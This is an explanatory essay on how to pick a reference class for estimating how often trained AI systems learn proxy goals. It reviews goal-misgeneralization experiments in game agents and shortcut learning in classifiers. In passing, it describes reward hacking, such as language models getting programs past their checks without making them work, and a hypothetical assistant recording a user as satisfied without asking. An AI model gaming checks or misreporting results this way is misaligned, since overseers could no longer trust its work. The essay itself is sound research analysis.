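# Choosing a reference class for how often trained AI systems learn proxy goals

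## What a reference class is and what the base rate would measure

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it until it scores well on some measure. The system may have learned a goal other than the one they intended, because different goals can earn the same score. A common way to estimate how likely this is for a newly trained system is to look at earlier systems, and sometimes at things that merely resemble them, and use the fraction that ended up with the wrong goal. Philosophers of probability call the set of earlier cases a *reference class* and the fraction a *base rate*. People who study AI risk disagree about which earlier cases belong in the set.

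### The basic terms

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example that illustrates most of the terms. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, someone trains an AI assistant to arrange the social life of a woman named Alice, who usually meets friends in restaurants. The *intended goal* is to arrange meetings wherever Alice prefers. "Arrange meetings in restaurants" is a *proxy goal*, one that would have led to nearly the same bookings during training. Suppose also (this detail is an addition) that the assistant earned a point each time Alice was happy with a booking. Those points are the *training reward*, the score that training increased. When the pandemic arrives, Alice wants video calls, but an assistant with the proxy goal keeps booking restaurants. This is a *separating situation*, one in which the two goals require different behaviour.

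Suppose that 40 earlier assistants of this kind went through a pandemic and 6 of them kept booking restaurants. The base rate is 6 in 40, or 15%. Someone buying a new one might use 15% as a *prior*, the probability they assign before seeing any evidence about that particular assistant. They could then ask it for a video call and raise or lower that probability depending on how it responds.

Shah and colleagues count a system as pursuing a goal when its behaviour in some setting amounts to doing a certain task well. They do not require the system to represent the goal internally or to want anything.

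Theory alone does not give the probability. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose training includes a fraction α of separating situations. With the reward in each situation scaled to between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each separating situation and nothing in the others, where the best behaviour for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum, within a tolerance ε, so the agent is good enough to pass if α ≤ ε, for instance when separating situations make up 1% of training and the tolerance is 2%. If they make up 90% of the situations the agent meets after training, and it loses more than 0.5 in each, its average shortfall is more than 0.45.

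That proof establishes that the bad outcome can happen, but not how often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given model and training method to favor one solution over another that fits the training equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a more general result of the same form, that training which is ambiguous between two substantially different goals *may* yield an agent that pursues the wrong one. Shah and colleagues expect inductive bias to make one of the goals much more likely than the other in practice. Without a theory of that bias that covers large systems, people resort to counting cases to estimate the frequency.

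### The reference class problem

A new case can belong to several sets with different frequencies, which makes it unclear which frequency to use. The English logician John Venn described this problem in *The Logic of Chance*, in a passage from the 1876 edition quoted in the blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014). Suppose that eight out of ten men aged fifty live eleven years more. John Smith is fifty, so his chance of reaching sixty-one seems to be 0.8. But Smith is also an Englishman and has tuberculosis, and people with tuberculosis die at a different rate. If only three in ten fifty-year-old men with tuberculosis reach sixty-one, to invent a figure, then Smith's chance is 0.8 under one description and 0.3 under another. Venn's general point was that every individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes.

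Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who gave the problem its name, proposed in 1949 that we use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* illustrates this rule with a neighbour's dachshund named Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, and nobody knows anything more specific, 0.05 is a reasonable probability that Flint has them. Reliable statistics for dachshunds would replace that figure, because dachshunds are a narrower class that still contains Flint. Under this rule, John Smith's reference class would be consumptive Englishmen aged fifty, if there are reliable statistics on them.

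In 2007, the philosopher Alan Hájek found the rule inadequate. "Reliable" is vague, since records of a thousand men are better than records of fifty and the rule sets no cut-off. Two classes can be equally narrow. Many pairs of classes can't be ranked by narrowness, such as Englishmen and consumptives, which overlap without either containing the other. Thorn gives an example in which sixty percent of small-breed dogs and forty percent of boarhounds live at least twelve years, a dachshund is both, and no figures exist for dachshunds. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such cases. Thorn finds it reasonable to conclude that the probability that Flint, a dachshund, lives that long is between 0.4 and 0.6, though the true frequency among dachshunds could fall outside that range. A language model trained with rewards presents much the same problem, because it belongs with other language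 models and with other reward-trained agents, and there may be no good figures for the overlap.

A reference class can also be too narrow. The narrowest class containing Flint is Flint alone, where the frequency is either 0 or 1 and nobody yet knows which. A worse choice would be to group Flint with every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. That class is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, but its survival rate is close to zero because every other dog in it was chosen for having died young. A list of well-known AI failures with the new system added at the end would have the same defect.

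Thorn thinks that Hájek's scepticism depends on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version, and that people who call the reference class problem fatal usually only describe it. This is partly right, since a better rule can exclude one-member classes and rigged ones, and Thorn offers criteria for doing so. But Thorn does not discuss overlapping classes in any detail, and they are the hard part for AI.

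Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects Bayesians as well as people who define probability as a frequency. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which they revise as evidence comes in. A very permissive Bayesian, who accepts any internally consistent set of beliefs, avoids the problem but cannot explain why such probabilities should guide anybody's decisions. A Bayesian who wants the prior to depend on the facts has to choose which facts, and that choice is the reference class problem again. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors read probabilities about individual patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar reply to him, that doctors would still have to decide which objective considerations to use.

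Hájek splits the problem into two questions. The first is what John Smith's probability of survival really *is*. Hájek answers that no such single number exists, because a probability always relates an outcome to a condition. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B from unconditional probabilities, as P(A and B) divided by P(B), but Hájek takes conditional probability as basic. P(survives | man of fifty) = 0.8 and P(survives | consumptive man of fifty) = 0.3 are then compatible, just as a town can be at different distances from two cities. The second question is which of these numbers to act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains open. A developer who must decide whether to release a system still has to answer it.

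*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who predicts many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. An insurer with a million policies can use such tools, but a forecaster with one new kind of AI system mostly cannot. This may be part of why arguments over AI so often turn into what participants call "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own.

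### Misgeneralization and misspecification

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways a system can come to do the wrong thing. In *goal misspecification*, the training objective fails to capture what the developers want. (When the objective is a reward, *reward misspecification* is the more exact name.) In *goal misgeneralization*, the system learns a goal that appears correct in training but turns out to be wrong later. Alice's assistant could end up booking only restaurants for either reason. If it earned points for every restaurant table it filled, the reward was wrong, and the assistant would be doing what it was rewarded for. If it earned points only when Alice was happy with the arrangement, the reward was right and the fixation on restaurants is misgeneralization. *Reward hacking* is different from both, and an example would be the assistant recording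 Alice as happy without asking her.

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one designers intend, the one they write down, and the one that best describes what the system does. Misspecification is a mismatch between the first two, and misgeneralization is a mismatch between the written objective and the system's behaviour. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the same distinction and argue that the gap between objective and behaviour never fully closes, because training uses a finite sample and many functions fit any finite sample. They conclude that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective. This does not imply a base rate near 100% for proxy goals, because one misclassified photograph is enough to make their conclusion true, and that error need not involve a goal.

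*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both failures can occur in the same system, and telling them apart can require facts that outsiders do not have. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suggest that the model misgeneralized because it saw few harmful requests in training, so "give an informative answer" fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters were split, and Shah and colleagues do not settle which failure occurred.

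*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats misgeneralization, misspecification and reward hacking as similar underlying failures that differ in technical detail. Counting them together will include many more cases than counting misgeneralization alone. That is reasonable for measuring how often systems do the wrong thing, but it is a mistake for finding out whether a *correct* reward is enough to produce the intended goal, because cases with a faulty reward are irrelevant to that question.

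### Three choices behind any base rate

A base rate is a fraction, so computing it requires first deciding what counts as a proxy outcome, what counts as one case, and which cases to include.

Definitions of the outcome already differ. Shah and colleagues exclude plain incompetence: when they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of its map, and they do not count that as pursuit of a wrong goal. They also require that the system could still have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ask only that the system earn low reward while its behaviour looks more like that of an agent optimising some reward than like a mechanism with no goal. A system that has lost the ability to do the intended task, but competently does something else, counts for Langosco and colleagues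 and not for Shah and colleagues. There are borderline cases too. Alice's assistant might book restaurants when the request is vague and set up a video call when Alice insists. And some systems never meet a separating situation. If 100 systems finish training, 30 of them meet one, and 12 of those 30 follow the proxy, the rate is 40% or 12% depending on what one does with the other 70. (I would be hard to defend the 12%, since it treats untested systems as successes.)

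The unit of counting can matter even more. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. The study therefore contains 108 agents, 29,808 combinations of agent and pair, and almost three million runs. It has far fewer independent cases, because 96 of the agents are copies of the other 12 with a further stage of training, and all of them share one training method and one family of mazes. The choice of unit changes the rate as well as the sample size. Suppose one of ten agents chases a proxy in all 100 of its test runs and the other nine do so in 5 runs each. The proxy is then chased in 14.5% of runs, but 10% of agents usually chase it and 100% chase it at least once.

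Brown and Young's tests also show that a large dataset can easily contain few cases relevant to a base rate. An agent trained to reach a single object meets that object in only 23 of the 276 pairs. In the other 253, it chooses between two objects it was not trained to reach, so neither choice is the intended one. The results are evidence of what such agents come to prefer, which is what Brown and Young set out to study, but most of them cannot go into a base rate for proxy goals.

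Published examples are a poor sample to use as a reference class. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of theirs to display the failure, so the examples are little help in judging how likely it is. They would like someone to estimate what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to misgeneralization when those features later change. That fraction would be a base rate, with the feature as its unit. Their collection also includes a language model that picked up an unwanted habit from ten worked examples in a prompt, with no further training. A reference class of trained systems might reasonably exclude that case.

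People who want a prior for a new AI system usually draw on four kinds of case. The first is game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. These are the standard demonstrations, and they include an agent that ran to the end of each level of the game CoinRun instead of going for the coin. The second is image and text classifiers, which often rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, such as the leaves behind an insect. The third is language models, which sometimes get high scores by exploiting a flaw in their reward or tests, for instance by getting a program past its checks without making it work. The fourth is humans, since natural selection favoured the spread of genes and people mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

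## Game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning

The standard evidence that a system can learn a proxy goal even when its reward is correct comes from small game-playing agents. Researchers control everything such an agent encounters during training, so they can move one object afterwards and watch where the agent goes.

### How the training works

The agent is a neural network that takes in a picture of the game and outputs a probability for each possible move. At first it moves almost at random. The training program lets it play for a while, then adjusts the network so that moves followed by more reward than expected become more probable and moves followed by less become less probable. The part of the network that chooses moves is called the *actor*, and the part that supplies the expected amount, by estimating how much reward is still to come, is called the *critic*. Later rewards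 count for slightly less. With a typical discount of 0.999 per step, a coin reached after 100 steps counts for about 90% as much as a coin reached at once, so a quicker route to the same reward counts for more.

If an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level, "go to the coin" and "go right" produce the same moves and earn the same reward, so training can strengthen either. When the coin is placed elsewhere, the agent's behavior depends largely on which of the two was easier for the network to learn.

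### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates every level, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Agents typically trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. The coin still had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

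"Go to the end wall" explains this behaviour as well as "go right" does. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but this one passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The agent's actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies. It also remains open whether "go right" is a goal or closer to a habit of movement. A behavioural definition, like the one Langosco and colleagues use, doesn't distinguish the two. The 114 episodes measure how consistent one agent was, not how often separately trained agents learn the proxy, though the failure in each game recurred when Langosco and colleagues repeated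 the training with different random seeds.

In the first maze game, a mouse looked for cheese that was always in the upper right corner in training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, and the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

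In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran one of these mice, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block, through about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, more often when the cheese was close, and three distances were enough to predict the outcome 82% of the time. Inside the network they found eleven channels (grids of numbers that each respond to some feature of the maze) that tracked where the cheese was. They could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze by overwriting a single number in one of these channels. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows. A count of failures would therefore include this mouse if one clear pursuit of the corner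 is enough, but not if the criterion is what the mouse usually does.

In the second maze game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Nothing in training distinguished "lines" from "yellow things", so whether this is a failure depends on which of the two the designer wanted.

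The 89% is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that the game shrinks each picture before the network receives it. This erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, so in many of the tests the agent couldn't see the red line. They then trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze without this defect. Most of the first hundred still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

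Their explanation is that a screen makes yellow out of red and green light, which the network receives as separate channels. It can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, depending on accidents of training such as the random seed. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. So much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from an arbitrary choice of channel, though some of it remains unexplained. Brown and Young found that shape guided agents more strongly than colour in their own mazes, so even the direction of the failure does not carry over reliably between sets of mazes.

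Keys and Chests differs because the proxy is a means to the intended goal. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only wasted time. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Another interpretation is that it was pursuing chests but overvalued keys as a way to open them. The first interpretation has some support, because the agent sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen.

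### How rare separating situations must be

In the basic versions of these games, the agent never had to choose between the two goals during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when it has to choose in a small share α of the training levels.

Their first theorem, that a proxy-pursuing agent can pass training when α is at most the tolerance ε, looks like this in symbols. Write V(π, T) for the average intended reward that an agent with policy π (its rule for choosing moves) earns on the training levels T, and V(π, D) for the same thing on the levels D that it meets afterwards. Rewards run from 0 to 1. A share β of the later levels are separating, and in each separating level some policy that is perfect for the proxy loses more than C of the intended reward. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which all of the following hold:

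- V(π, T) ≥ max V(·, T) − ε, so it passes training;
- π is optimal for the proxy goal on D;
- V(π, D) < max V(·, D) − βC, so it does badly on the intended goal afterwards.

An α just above ε does not necessarily exclude an agent that loses more than C in every separating training level. Such an agent falls short by more than αC on average, so training that gets within ε excludes it once αC ≥ ε. With C = 0.5 and ε = 2%, α must be at least 4%. The experiments matter because, in practice, nobody knows ε for a given training run.

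Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every agent on separating levels.

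With standard training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, agents failed in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until α reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, they failed only when α was below about 1%. The agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in the separating levels, so they had kept their skills but were using them to pursue the proxy.

Under the published settings, a run of Cheese in the Corner goes through roughly 1.5 million mazes, so at α = 1% the mouse met about 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner. It still did not learn to go to the cheese reliably.

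In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that a larger share improved it further. They tested nothing between 0 and 2%, so a smaller share might also be enough. The 2% figure would have been wrong as a rule of thumb for two of the three later games, and neither group isolated the reason for the difference.

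The threshold also depends partly on design choices that have little to do with α. In Cheese on a Dish, the network received the cheese's position in one channel and the dish's position in six identical channels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish channel to make the failure clearer. When they gave the dish a single channel, standard training was fairly robust even at small α. Training length also matters. At α = 0.1%, agents in this game gradually stopped failing when training continued past 200 million steps, which fits the theorem if longer training lowers ε. At smaller α, even 1.5 billion steps helped little.

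There is more direct evidence that pursuing a proxy can be a stage of learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a mouse in a simplified Cheese in the Corner. The cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the maze in the rest. The mouse first moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed firmly for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and later it went straight to the cheese. Their theory predicts this progression from simple policies that lose more reward to complex ones that lose less. The same training run could count as a proxy case or a success depending on when someone stopped it, even though most episodes distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner.

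### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a method that changes which levels the agent trains on. The agent's *regret* in a level is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets. A second process, called the adversary, finds levels with high regret and adds them to training. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary adds more of these levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

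The second theorem gives a guarantee for the ideal version. Suppose training brings the agent's worst-case regret, over every mix of levels, within ε of the lowest achievable. Because the agent can observe the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. The agent's regret is then at most ε on *any* mix of levels, including the one it meets after training, whatever the size of α.

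Real adversaries fall short of this. They keep a stock of levels with high estimated regret, and the more advanced ones also edit those levels slightly to make similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried worked at α = 1%, where standard training failed. The strongest combination, which edited levels and calculated the best achievable reward exactly, worked in all three games at every α above zero, down to one level in 100,000. But exact calculation is practical only in small mazes. When the same editing method had to estimate regret from the best score the agent had reached in a level, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. High scores are hard to reach by chance where chests are scarce, so the estimates were misleading.

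The guarantee also needs a correct reward in the separating levels and a way to generate such levels. At α = 0, the adversary can't find a separating level unless its edits can create one. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) ran into a similar limit in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They had the language model GPT-4 Turbo compare runs through mazes with the cheese moved, built a new reward from its preferences, and then continued training the mouse in its original mazes. This improved the mouse's results for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region they tried, but it did not help when the cheese had always been in exactly the same corner. GPT-4 usually pointed out that the corner and the cheese were impossible to tell apart, but this was of little use because the cheese was still always in the corner in the mazes where the mouse trained.

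The base rate also depends on whether the mix of training levels was fixed. Two agents with the same game, reward and α can differ in whether they learn the proxy because one trained on a fixed mix and the other did not.

### Failures that researchers built on purpose

The experimenters designed these games to produce the failure. Langosco and colleagues picked a proxy, linked it to the reward throughout training, and then removed the link. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the values of α, and in one game gave the proxy six channels and the goal one. A failure rate computed over such experiments mostly reflects those choices. Suppose agents in some game fail only when α is below a threshold just under 10%. A researcher who tests α at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% will record four failures out of five, and one who tests at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% will record none. Both results are correct,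 but neither 80% nor 0% is a sensible prior for a new system whose α nobody has measured.

People who rely on these cases can reasonably reply that the conditions for the failure are common in real problems. Langosco and colleagues argue this about two conditions, training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but not afterward. A designer who has not thought of a particular proxy will not include levels that rule it out, and may unintentionally end up with an α near zero. This seems right, and it makes the α = 0 experiments less artificial than they look. But Langosco and colleagues add that the two conditions are not sufficient, and that the outcome depends mostly on the inductive bias of the network and training method. Experiments in which somebody sets α by hand also cannot show how often real training fails to rule out a proxy that an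 agent might readily learn.

Agents trained on unaltered games provide better evidence on this point. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on ordinary Atari games and tested them on about 30 altered versions of 17 games, most of them meant to be easier. In one version of the road-crossing game Freeway, the cars stand still. Every type of agent did significantly worse overall on the altered versions, while human players adapted far better. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. When the opponent stands still after returning the ball, the agents play worse, although the game should be easier.

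Proxies therefore arise even in training environments that nobody designed to produce them, though Blüml and colleagues still chose the alterations with shortcuts in mind. It is much less clear from their results how often agents learn proxy *goals*. The Pong agent relies on the wrong cue for the ball's position and then misses the ball, which looks like a loss of competence at the intended goal. An agent that went on skilfully doing something else, as in CoinRun, would suggest a proxy goal, but a drop in score does not distinguish the two cases. The count should also exclude failures that already appear in training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes small language models that steered into water because this ended the game and avoided the penalty for each further step, and they scored poorly throughout.

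Brown and Young's agents are closer to having goals in the required sense. They fitted a single score for each object. For about 90% of the object pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, although the agents had never been trained to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage with a different target. An agent's earlier training can therefore affect which proxy it follows, and a reference class defined only by the final stage will mix agents that behave differently. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed and used one network design throughout, so how far these results hold for other kinds of agent is still unknown.

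## Image and text classifiers that rely on shortcuts

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences. Counting classifiers as evidence about proxy goals adds a large set of cases, many from ordinary datasets that nobody designed to produce a failure. But a classifier may not have a goal at all, so its reliance on a shortcut may not count as a proxy goal.

Training adjusts a classifier to give the correct label a higher probability. The score depends only on the label, so the classifier can improve by using any feature that usually accompanies the correct one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes a network that could recognise monkeys but labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human. In its training photographs, guitars tended to appear with people and not with monkeys, so treating a guitar as a sign of a human improved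 the score. Testing the network on more photographs from the same collection would not expose the problem, because guitars appear with people there too.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four networks classified correctly. They then used a program to combine the shape from one picture with the texture from another, for instance a cat with the skin of an elephant, which produced 1,280 pictures in 16 categories.

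When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the figure was 22.1%, and for the other three networks it ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

A network can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate distant patches to each other. Its top five predictions included the right label for 70% of ImageNet pictures. They also repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the patch network was trained on these pictures, its top-five accuracy was only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape label in 81% of the conflict-test answers that matched either shape or texture, so the preference for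 texture came largely from the training data.

An image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, as Geirhos and colleagues told their participants, so the test measures whether shape or texture determines the answer. Whether the result is a failure depends on what the designer wanted, as with the yellow gem and the red line in the maze experiments.

### Word overlap

The sentence-inference task has correct answers. The system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words as the first sentence but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

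McCoy and colleagues suspected that networks would answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. In MNLI, the standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. Those 261 separating examples made up about 0.07% of the training set, which is the counterpart of α in the maze games. Even they were weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked. A network could handle those pairs with another shortcut, treating such a negation as a sign that the sentences contradict each other.

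To find out which rule networks had learned, McCoy and colleagues generated a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of them. The researchers tested four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS, all four systems were nearly always right when the overlap rule was right. When the rule was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would give 50%. On those pairs, BERT scored 39% for one type of sentence joined by "and", and 0% when the subject and object changed places.

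Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves of the test, which suggests that they were not using the overlap rule.

Adding 30,000 pairs of the same types to the training set largely fixed the problem for three of the systems. The fourth ignored word order, so it could not have solved some of the types. About 3.5% of the enlarged training set contradicted the overlap rule, though the paper did not establish how few such pairs would have been enough. The added training also had side effects. When McCoy and colleagues left out pairs in which a passive sentence does imply the second sentence, BERT scored 0% on such pairs, possibly because it had learned that passive sentences never imply anything.

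### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a shortcut that is hard for people to see. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The records showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

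The study measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images, sorting by hospital alone gives 0.861, without looking at the lungs. In about 73% of such pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so sorting by hospital ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both images come from the same hospital and tie, so half of those pairs count as correct, which brings the total to about 0.86.

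A network could easily use the hospital as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. X-rays carry clues to the hospital, such as the marker that technicians place to show the patient's left side. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from NIH alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

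Hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, but varied how they divided the cases between the hospitals. A network trained with rates of 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other did better on new images from those hospitals than a network trained with equal rates, but no better on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue, although Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise.

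A drop in accuracy on outside data is not enough to show that a model relies on a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* describes models trained on medical images with the relevant region removed. These models scored close to 0.5 on outside data, as one would expect if they relied on clues specific to their training data, but models trained on only the relevant region often did about as badly.

### The dispute over texture

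Later work has challenged the texture result. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the new texture covered the background of the conflict pictures as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage, while people answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the measured preference for shape about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

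Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a fine grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. However, they also found that the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, so the 80% may overstate how well the network does without texture.

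*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ImageNet-trained networks of the same general type could choose among all their usual labels, they recognised the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. The published percentages leave out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim and colleagues also built cleaner pictures that present shape and texture separately. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new pictures and 0.77 on the old ones.

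These results show that the original percentages are not a precise measurement, but they do not establish that networks follow shape when it conflicts with texture. A network might recognise objects well from either feature alone and still follow texture whenever the two disagree. Those disagreements matter for proxy goals because they separate networks that follow the proxy from networks that follow the intended feature. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of conflict pictures, while networks that also learned from language moved markedly towards shape. The new set keeps the basic design that the critics dispute, so it does not settle the matter.

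The preference also depends on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues found that the same type of network relied much more on texture when trained on satellite images, and more on colour when trained on medical images. Texture may well be the right feature for recognising a field or a residential area from above.

### Larger and pretrained models

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before training it for a particular task. It can remove a shortcut if it has already taught the model the intended distinction. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a small network trained from scratch on pictures of dogs and cats mostly followed a shortcut, but the same network mostly followed the animal when it was pretrained on ImageNet. This was a favourable case because ImageNet contains dogs and cats. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks were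 also pretrained on ImageNet, which contains nothing comparable for pneumonia.

Comparing old and new models might overstate how much size matters. Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and people both kept 76% of their accuracy when local shape was destroyed. A model of the same size trained without captions kept 64%, and another trained without captions kept 73%. Kim and colleagues found that two families of large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, relied mainly on shape in their test.

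Larger chest X-ray models still rely on shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays of healthy patients, and every existing model they tested also raised its scores for other diseases. In Ark+, the large pretrained model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these increases may be legitimate, since the generator often enlarged the heart as well, and some diseases occur together. Of two versions of one model, the one trained on data from more hospitals showed more signs of shortcuts. Training on the edited images greatly reduced the effect.

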